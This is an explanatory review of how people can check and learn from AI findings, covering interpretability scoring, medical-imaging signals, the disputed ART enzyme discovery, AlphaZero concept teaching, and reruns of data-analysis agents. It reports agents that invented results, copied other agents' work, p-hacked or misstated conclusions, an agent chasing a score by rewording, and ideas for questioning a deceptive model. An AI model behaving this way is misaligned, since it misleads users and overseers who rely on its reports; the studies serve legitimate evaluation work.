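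These tools get past a limit of human perception, since no person could read "song" off a list of numbers. But for the secret words, HARP made a single search and named the main theme of the texts it found, which a person with the same database could also have done. People also have to think of an answer before they can plant it, so these tests can show whether a tool finds an ordinary idea in unreadable data, but not whether it would recognise an idea that nobody has had.

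HARP probably could not explain an activation that resembled nothing people had written about, because its database would contain no useful neighbours to retrieve. When Balasubramanian and Feizi first tried it on summaries of bills from the US Congress, it did poorly because the database contained very little legal text, and it recovered once they added some. The oracles may have a similar limitation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and that many apparent successes come from paraphrasing the text near the activation. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that methods that rely on training do not yet extract insights beyond their training data.

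### When human experts scored lowest

In a report on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared agents directly with people. They first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 Gemma features by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature was about the model's next word. Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word list of weekdays and time ranges for a feature they could describe in 14. The other two were false; one described a feature for tokens ending in "u" as detecting "short substrings".

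They then built an agent that could test its hypotheses on new sentences and change a feature's value to see the effect. Interpretability researchers wrote descriptions of the same features using Neuronpedia, a website with similar tools. For the 27 features that all three described, the average scores were as follows, in per cent:

| Source of the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
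|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Agent with tools | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Delphi | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |

The embedding score compares numerical summaries of the description and the sentences. The agent and Delphi each had the best average on 13 features, and the experts had the best average on one.

Perhaps people understand these features less well than language models do. The experts had a full set of tools, yet their detection scores were only a little above the 50% that guessing would give. They also did badly on the features that should have been easiest. On the five features where a single token accounted for at least half of the activity, the experts averaged 70.0% and the agent 91.6%. On the five most diffuse features, the agent's lead was smaller, at 74.2% to 59.5%. If the experts lost points only because messy features need complicated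 descriptions, one would expect the agent's lead to be larger on the diffuse features. Razgar also claims, on a personal project page, that an automated system often surpassed human experts on neurons whose function was already known, but this is weak evidence.

But the individual cases suggest that the scoring model couldn't apply careful descriptions correctly. Delphi described one feature as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human expert's description, which also included "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, scored 59%. Another expert's description, of grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%, although it had proved accurate when people tested it by hand. An uninformative description should score about 50%, so the scoring model must have been misapplying this one. The experts were less than two points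 behind Delphi on the embedding score, which doesn't require a model to apply the description as a rule.

The agent's behaviour also suggests a problem with the score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then reworded its description 45 times in pursuit of a 2% gain, without investigating further. It rarely changed a feature's value, because what it learned that way didn't raise its score. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent.

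The second explanation seems more likely to me than the first would be on these figures alone, but the experiment can't settle the matter.

Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria by which the human descriptions count as better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, both wrote the automated descriptions and did the scoring. Researchers could test whether the extra detail helps a reader who can follow it by giving people all the descriptions and asking them to predict where each feature is active.

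Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves limit how well any description can score. Consistent with this, the best score by any method fell from 91.6% on the most concentrated features to 76.7% on the most diffuse. But the experts' results are poor evidence for such a limit, because it would hold all three methods to about the same level, and the experts scored at least 14 points below the other two. The evidence for superhuman interpretation is no stronger. Delphi, which looks at a set of examples once, scored slightly higher than an agent that could run experiments, and both mostly described things like common phrases and the names of months.

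### Whether an explanation helps a person

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, survey mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. They propose judging its claims in five ways. Four concern the network, such as whether an explanation identifies the parts that really cause a behaviour and whether the finding survives a change of random seed. The fifth is whether people can understand and use the explanation, and one of its measures is:

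explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people can predict 60% of a model's outputs unaided and 75% after reading an explanation, the explanation's utility is 0.15. Detection scores usually have no such baseline, and a machine, not a person, reads the explanations. Barez and colleagues define debugging utility as the increase in the probability that a person fixes an error when given an explanation. They admit that such studies are expensive, and that an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher but not to a doctor.

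Asking people to rate explanations is cheaper, but *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) describes existing methods as noisy, costly and typically limited to the inputs on which a feature is most active. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that features look misleadingly tidy on those inputs. Even a correct explanation may be of little use. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that single features were often uninteresting even when their automatic descriptions were right, and that groups of related features revealed more.

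Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a stricter standard, that an explanation should let an expert notice when the model is wrong. In one example, a medical model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because that is common at the patient's age. The doctor knows this doesn't hold for the patient and can correct the model permanently. Such corrections depend on the expert being right. In another example, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the proposed correction shifts the model's diagnosis from a lung infection towards jet lag. Many doctors would worry more about a blood clot in the lungs, which long flights make more likely.

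These measures suit someone who has to decide whether to trust a model. But like the test with chess grandmasters, they would miss a correct explanation that nobody could understand.

Automated interpretation now extends from single features to circuits, the groups of connected parts that produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues rate its robustness to deception as low and want people to keep checking it. One explaining model can repeat the same mistake across every feature it describes. Among other safeguards, the researchers suggest testing the system on features with known explanations and having experts review a random sample of perhaps 5% of its output without knowing which items an automated check has flagged.

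A 5% sample of the descriptions for an autoencoder with 16,000 features would contain 800 descriptions. If 38% of the autoencoder's descriptions were inadequate, as in Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, reviewers could probably estimate that rate to within four percentage points. But any particular description would have only a 5% chance of being reviewed. Barez and colleagues also suggest that people examine the features whose descriptions sound relevant to safety, but this check would miss a dangerous feature that the system had labelled as something harmless.

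## Cases where machines found patterns people had missed, and attempts to teach them

Most of the features in those experiments represented things people already knew, but machines have occasionally found patterns in real data that trained people had missed. The clearest cases come from medical images, because a patient's record can contain the right answer even when nobody can see it in the image.

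### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. They did not know that these photographs also showed whether a patient was male or female. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google reported in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* that a neural network could predict a patient's sex from them. They trained the network on data from 284,335 patients and tested it on other people's photographs. Given one photograph from a random man and one from a random woman, it would correctly identify which was the man's 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

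The researchers could confirm the network's predictions against the patients' recorded sex, but this didn't show which features of the images the network had used. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the predictions highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), both of which doctors had been examining for generations.

Five years later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*, Delavari and colleagues turned the signal into something people could learn. They trained their own network, studied its maps, and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female retinas might differ. Nine of these differences held up when measured in a separate set of photographs, and five of those nine held up again in another set. For example, men's eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic disc. The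 researchers then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been no better than chance, or than a group of 31 non-experts, at telling male from female retinas, and who did much better after the lesson.

This method didn't require anyone to trust the network. The researchers used it to decide where to look, then tested each idea with ordinary measurements on photographs that had played no part in suggesting it. The second test eliminated four ideas that had passed the first. The study can't establish that the network itself relies on the five remaining differences. They are real, but the network may also use others that nobody has described.

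### Race in X-rays

In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but the networks achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The networks also did well on images from other hospitals. The researchers could not describe the signal the networks were using.

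The researchers tested whether the networks were relying on differences in body size or in how common certain diseases were. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave a score of only 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diseases gave 0.61. The researchers also cropped the images, added noise and filtered out detail. The networks could still predict race from some filtered images that no longer looked like X-rays to radiologists.

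So the signal exists, but nobody had a description of it to test or teach. Gichoya and colleagues worried that a network looking for disease might use race in its diagnoses and make more mistakes with some patients than with others, and that a radiologist who checked its work against the image would have no way of noticing.

Both cases are good evidence that machines can detect things in images that people can't. They are much weaker evidence about agents, because people chose the question in each study and supplied thousands of correct answers for the network to learn from.

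### A disputed discovery in the DNA of viruses

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes a search with a much vaguer goal. Anthropic hoped that Claude would find oddities in public databases similar to the repeating sequence in bacterial DNA that first led researchers to notice CRISPR. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

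The search concentrated on reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, selected about 3,500 candidates, and narrowed them to 20. The agents used about 210 million tokens, or roughly a thousand per enzyme, so they probably relied on conventional software for much of the sifting. One agent found a repeating pattern in raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions. Two genes lay beside the repeats, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for a protein whose function is unknown. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

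Other scientists had already identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the second protein as parts of a larger system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*.

Anyone with the sequence can check the repeats by counting them. Human scientists at Anthropic found in laboratory experiments that the repeats give rise to a series of distinct short RNAs, as repeats do in CRISPR. But nobody knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. The work has not been peer reviewed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it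 "preliminary", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

The claim that nobody had found the system before was harder to check, because an agent can only search work that people have published. A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disclosed unpublished research on what he called "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In The Insider's Russian article *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago, using data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic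 says its AI had found for itself. Over the past three years he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

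If Claude had absorbed Mestre's drafts in training, the agent may have recognised a human interpretation rather than made its own. The agents' logs could show how the agent arrived at the repeats, but they couldn't rule this out, since a model may draw on its training without the log showing it. If Anthropic is right, two parties independently interpreted the same kind of evidence in the same way. That would make the interpretation more credible, though less so than if they had used data from different experiments.

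Under either account, people were capable of finding ART. Mestre says he did, and Amodei has mentioned a Stanford University team that independently described a similar but distinct system. Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months to do what the agents did in 21 hours. The agents' advantage was the volume of DNA they could search, and the discovery did not depend on an idea unfamiliar to biologists.

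### How to extract a concept from AlphaZero

The best-documented case of a machine finding an idea unfamiliar to people is still that of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) explain in the journal version of their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, how they extracted concepts from the program and taught them to grandmasters.

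AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It combines this with a search that follows the possible consequences several moves ahead. Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it had considered and rejected, then recorded the network's activations at every position along both. They looked for a direction, v, along which the preferred line always scored at least as high as the other:

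minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most of them at zero. A v of all zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring a minimum gap between the two sides. If an activation had only three entries, (2, 1, 0) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 3) on the rejected one, the direction (1, 0, 0) would give 2 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one. A real activation has thousands of entries, and v has to satisfy the inequality at every step.

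The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something. They also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off later, which made v less likely to combine several unrelated ideas. To find ideas that people might lack, they used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves. Any ideas found only in the stronger version must have emerged late in its training.

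### The two filters

Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

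The second filter was whether the concept was missing from human games. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through the network, and the same number from AlphaZero's games. In one of the two layers they went on to search, the human positions varied along 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's along 8,269, about 5% more. They then tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number, k, of the human directions, and again from k of AlphaZero's:

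novelty = (error with k human directions) − (error with k AlphaZero directions)

A concept passed if this was positive for every k tested. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that remained, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

The novelty score is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it reflects only the games people have played. Grandmasters may understand an idea but rarely reach a position where they can use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones. That would fit *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which identified many human chess concepts in the network's activations even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

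### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part in the study described in a 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to find the best move in each puzzle, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have chosen it.

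| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to tempt Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move slightly weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, this lets White give up the queen four moves after the bishop's first move and still be better off. Tempting an opponent into a weakness is an old trick, but the researchers thought it was new to combine it with a queen sacrifice for long-term gain. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". On puzzles testing this concept,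 the same player's score rose from none of four to two of four.

Another concept involved accepting a loss of material in return for space and active pieces. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught the concept, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards because Black could keep an extra pawn. The researchers concluded that the grandmaster had probably not learned the concept.

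Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. If eight rises and two falls add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so it is unlikely to be luck alone, but it is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

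A bigger problem is that the trial had no control group. The researchers compared the student network with another that had studied random positions, but they describe no such comparison for the grandmasters, who might have improved just as much after looking at any 12 of AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters might also have done better because they had warmed up or now expected strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise this last possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they routinely look for unusual moves. The scoring could also have missed some learning, since the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

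The researchers call the trial a proof of concept, which seems fair. It shows that some of the world's best players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after seeing a few examples, but not that they learned any particular one of the 13 concepts. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions for the same length of time would help settle this, though there are few grandmasters of this strength to recruit.

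The researchers had trouble putting the concepts into words. They say it is not immediately clear what exactly the examples of the bishop concept have in common. A grandmaster who learned the concept could therefore use it without being able to explain it. This hardly matters in chess, because players can test a move by working through the replies. A doctor who learned a concept from a diagnostic system but couldn't explain it would find it much harder to justify a decision to a colleague.

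### Models as teachers

The grandmasters learned only by looking at AlphaZero's moves and couldn't ask it questions. Kim, who also worked on the chess study, and colleagues propose adding conversation. They imagine a version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that would identify what a player already understands, such as sacrifices, and what the player finds difficult, such as slow positional play. It would then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. The idea of setting puzzles at that level comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn most from tasks they can manage only with help.

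Such a teacher might also need new words. Kim and colleagues refer to a method that adds an invented word to a model's vocabulary for a concept that ordinary language doesn't quite capture. In their example, the chess teacher introduces an idea called "super_chess_37" and explains it gradually. A shared word would let people ask about the concept and compare it with others, which the grandmasters could not do.

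Kim and colleagues value the understanding even when it doesn't help anyone complete a task. They expect people to keep falling further behind the models without it. They think now is the best time to develop these methods, while language models are mostly cooperative and most of their knowledge is not yet superhuman.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model trying to deceive may leave out exactly what people most need to know, so for high-stakes safety work they recommend methods that inspect the network directly. They also suggest a way to question a model that might be deceptive. Researchers could switch off or amplify parts of the network while asking the model to explain the resulting changes, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could observe. The paper reports no experiment that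 tests this proposal.

Evaluation would be difficult even with an honest model. Each conversation depends on the learner's replies, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment or make a controlled comparison. When the knowledge is superhuman, the learner also can't easily tell whether the lesson is true. The chess study avoided this problem because AlphaZero's strength was beyond doubt. If a language model taught a biologist a new way of interpreting DNA, the biologist might come away with an idea that was clear and memorable but wrong. Testing the biologist on new cases would help only if the answers came from an independent source, because a high score against the model's own answers would merely show that the biologist had learned to agree with it.

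### Relying on a track record

Some philosophers doubt that people need to understand a system before they rely on it. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation too complex for anyone to follow step by step, if a reliable process produced them. They call this position computational reliabilism. They assess reliability by looking at the process's history of successes and failures, formal checks on the program, evidence that its results survive changes in its assumptions, and the judgement of experts in the field.

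London applies a similar argument to medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without a settled explanation of its effects. Plausible theories about the body have also led doctors to use treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London concludes that accuracy, carefully tested for a specific use, often matters more than an explanation.

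This argument is strong where good tests exist. People could establish that the retinal network distinguished men from women without knowing which features it used. Requiring an explanation first would have meant ignoring a correct result for five years.

The usual reply is that a system can be right for a reason that fails somewhere else. For example, in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. On new images from the same two sources, the network scored 0.931, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. On images from Indiana University, it scored 0.815.

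Networks could also identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, with more than 99.9% accuracy. Rating every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia, without looking at the patients' lungs, would have scored 0.861. Part of the network's apparent skill at diagnosis probably came from recognising the hospital, which did not help with X-rays from Indiana.

A reliabilist could fairly point out that Zech and colleagues discovered the problem through more testing, which is what London recommends. But they had to suspect that the hospital might matter before they could design the test. Someone who understands why a system works has a better idea of where it might stop working. The comparison with aspirin is also limited, because in a randomised trial chance decides which patients receive the drug, so other differences between the groups tend to balance out. The pneumonia network had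 no comparable protection against the difference between the hospitals.

A track record is even harder to rely on when the finding is the only one of its kind. People could compare the retinal network's thousands of predictions with medical records, but Claude's interpretation of the viral DNA is a single claim about a system whose function nobody knows. To judge it by track record, people would have to look at how often similar agents had been right before, and they could count only the cases where someone eventually worked out the answer. An agent could have an excellent record on those cases and still be unreliable on problems people can't solve.

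## Tests that rerun an agent on altered or identical data

When there is no track record to consult, a checker can still test an agent by running it again. The checker can give it data that contain no real patterns and see whether it reports one, or give the same data to many agents and compare their conclusions. Neither test requires the checker to follow the analysis, so both would still work if the analysis were too long or too strange for anyone to understand.

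### A negative control for an agent

A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also runs the test on samples known to be free of it. If those samples come back positive, the test is faulty. Scientists call this a negative control, and in April 2026 Rewolinski and colleagues proposed a version for agents. They make the control data by shuffling each column of a table separately. In the table of rental adverts, all the rents and floor areas would still be there, but a studio might now have the rent of a family house. Size and rent would no longer be related, apart from small coincidences. An agent that still concluded that larger flats cost more would be relying on common sense or its training rather than the data.

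The researchers also make five changes that shouldn't affect the answer. They add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with labels such as "feature1", or swap the names between columns. They also begin the question with a sentence expressing a strong belief that the answer is yes, or that it is no. These changes should expose an agent that relies on familiar column names or tells users what they want to hear. Swapping the names is a much harsher test than the others. The values and written descriptions of the columns stay the same, so an analyst who trusted the names could easily study the wrong column. Rewolinski and colleagues expect an experienced data scientist to cope with this, which seems optimistic.

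They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets from BLADE, the benchmark of published research questions. For each dataset, the agent analyzed the real data 100 times and the shuffled data 100 times, with each of the five changes applied 20 times to each version. It answered each time with a number from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers draw 100 answers at random from the 100 they have, allowing repeats, and average them. They do this 10,000 times, and the dataset passes if fewer than 5% of the averages are 50 or lower.

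The Overlap check compares the answers on real data with those on shuffled data. The researchers draw a smooth curve through each set of answers and measure the area that the two curves share:

OVL = ∫ min(f_alt(x), f_null(x)) dx

Here f_alt is the curve for the real data and f_null the curve for the shuffled data. For a simpler example, suppose the answers are sorted into three bins. On shuffled data, 60% are low, 30% are in the middle and 10% are high. On real data, 10% are low, 30% are in the middle and 60% are high. The smaller percentages in each bin are 10%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 50%, an overlap of 0.5. An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers have nothing in common, and 1 means they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues require an overlap below 0.2, so this example would fail.

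An agent that always answered 80 would pass the Yes check, even though its overlap would be 1. An agent that answered 40 on real data and 10 on shuffled data would have an overlap near 0 but fail the Yes check, because it had found some evidence in the real data, but not enough for a yes.

The researchers first tried the checks on artificial outcomes, where they could control how much of the variation the other columns explained. When the columns explained nothing, all 11 datasets failed both checks. As the columns explained more, the answers generally rose and the overlap fell. In two datasets the answers fell instead, because the question asked about an effect in the opposite direction.

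### Eleven research questions

On the real research questions, the agent's average answers were as follows:

| Question | Shuffled data | Real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect teaching ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
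| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which capuchin monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
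| Does a simplified web page help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's tendency to copy the majority vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and the schools dataset, caschools, passed only the Yes check. For each of the 11 questions, at least one run on the real data gave a positive answer, so someone who asked only once could have received a yes to any of them.

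The schools dataset had a slightly stronger average result than the mortgage dataset, 55.8 compared with 53.5, but the answers about schools varied more. They also overlapped more with the control, at 0.280 compared with 0.102 for mortgages. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the agent's yes about schools can't be clearly distinguished from its behaviour on noise.

The figures suggest a milder explanation. The agent's average on the shuffled schools data was only 17, so it rarely claimed to find an effect there. The overlap must come mostly from runs on the real data in which it answered no. Perhaps the agent considered the simple link between class size and test scores in some runs and adjusted for family wealth in others. In that case the user needs to ask a more precise question, whereas an agent that often said yes to noise would need replacing. Users can tell these two problems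 apart by checking the average on the shuffled data, but not from a high overlap alone.

The verdicts also depend on the cut-off. The schools dataset would have passed with a limit of 0.3, and the mortgage dataset would have failed with a limit of 0.1. To see how many runs a user needs, the researchers took smaller samples of the answers and compared each verdict with the one from all 100. For eight datasets, five to ten runs gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time. The schools verdict matched less than half the time until the samples contained about 50 runs, and the mortgage verdict didn't become stable until about 100. A sample that large is almost certain to match the full set, so these results can't show that the mortgage dataset would pass again in another 100 runs.

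The researchers also tried a different control, in which an artificial signal explained 1% of the variation in the outcome. The football and mortgage datasets then failed the test. Even a very weak pattern can be statistically significant in a large dataset, so the agent tended to answer yes on the control as well. This stricter control would suit a school that wants to know whether smaller classes help enough to justify hiring more teachers.

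### How the agent found effects in noise

In some runs, the agent confidently answered yes on shuffled data. P-hacking can produce such answers. It means trying different analyses until one gives a low p-value, then presenting that one as the finding. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Running 20 independent tests on pure noise gives a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one p-value below 0.05.

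One cause was that the agent misread its own statistics. In a shuffled version of the data on affairs, 25.7% of people without children had had an affair, compared with 24.7% of people with children. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, far from significant. It still concluded that the data provided evidence for the effect and answered 80, although its instructions were to answer no in such cases.

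The other cause was p-hacking. With shuffled data on 629 children at eight sites, the agent found that neither age nor site affected how often the children copied other people, and that age didn't affect whether they preferred to copy the majority. But a few sites seemed to differ in this preference, with a lowest p-value of about 0.006, and the agent answered 70. It listed the tests that had found nothing, so a careful reader could have objected, but a report that mentioned only the last test would have been much more convincing.

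In a separate experiment, Rewolinski and colleagues looked for where analyses diverge. A language model compared repeated runs step by step and found that the choice of main variable varied least and the final conclusion varied most. That fits the affairs example, in which the agent did the calculations correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is would take less computing than rerunning the analysis. The researchers had a second Codex agent read each finished analysis and predict how many of 100 reasonable reruns would give a more positive answer. They compared its predictions with the actual runs using a rank correlation, in which 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement about the order. The correlation was 0.34 for real data and 0.18 for shuffled data, and most predictions were between 30 and 70.

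The paper calls this self-reported confidence, but it came from a reviewer that was not allowed to run its own analyses. It also measures how well an agent can guess the spread of other answers, which is different from knowing how likely its own answer is to be true. The results are a good reason not to replace reruns with a stated confidence, but they are weaker evidence about whether the original agent could tell when it was probably wrong.

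### Many analysts with the same data

Human researchers also disagree when they analyse identical data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the football dataset that later became part of BLADE. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found significant evidence that darker-skinned players received more red cards and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

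In 2022, Breznau and colleagues had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and the teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The organisers recorded many of the teams' decisions, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in results. In a 2024 study by Menkveld and colleagues, 164 finance teams tested six hypotheses about a market. The differences between teams were about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. That study involved 343 researchers and about 27 years' worth of work, so nobody could run a study like this every time a dataset needed interpreting.

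Agents make this kind of study easy to run. Bertran and colleagues used four language models and three datasets: the football data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American election surveys. The agents used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so that agents wouldn't seem to disagree just because they had measured different things. The agents made all the other decisions.

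Another agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, audited the full record of every analysis. This was necessary because, in early trials, some agents had invented results and others had repeated published findings without analysing the data. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The results of the runs that passed still differed, and on the television question they differed in the direction of the effect.

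The auditor had weaknesses of its own. When the instructions were neutral, it passed 95% of the analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it was based on, and between 71% and 81% of those by the other three models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but the auditor may also have overlooked mistakes that it would have made itself. In fewer than 1% of runs, an agent misstated the direction of its result, for example by reporting support for the hypothesis when its own estimate contradicted it. The auditor didn't reliably catch these errors, although doing so requires only comparing plus and minus signs. The researchers corrected them with a simple program.

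In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated the finance study with 150 Claude Code agents and ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market. The agents tested six hypotheses in about 25 hours, at a cost of $1,558. Gao and Xiao had to keep the agents in separate containers because some had found and copied other agents' results in trial runs.

The agents often disagreed because they had measured different things. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be true if the price of a share rose. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the answers about volume. Other differences came from choices that look more technical. Among agents that used the same statistic to judge market efficiency, those that ignored its plus or minus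 sign found a typical change of +1.6% a year, and those that kept the sign found −0.6%.

Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on the reports. In response, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but their answers were about as far apart as before. When the agents saw the five highest-rated reports, the spread of answers among those using the same kind of measure fell by 80% to 99% wherever they converged. But many agents seem to have copied the reports, with little analytical reason to change. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

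### Choices that checklists miss

Explaining why analysts disagree requires identifying the decisions they made. Bertran and colleagues used a fixed list of 21 kinds of decision for the football data. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that a third of the 1,120 decisions extracted from 207 of the football analyses did not fit any of the 21.

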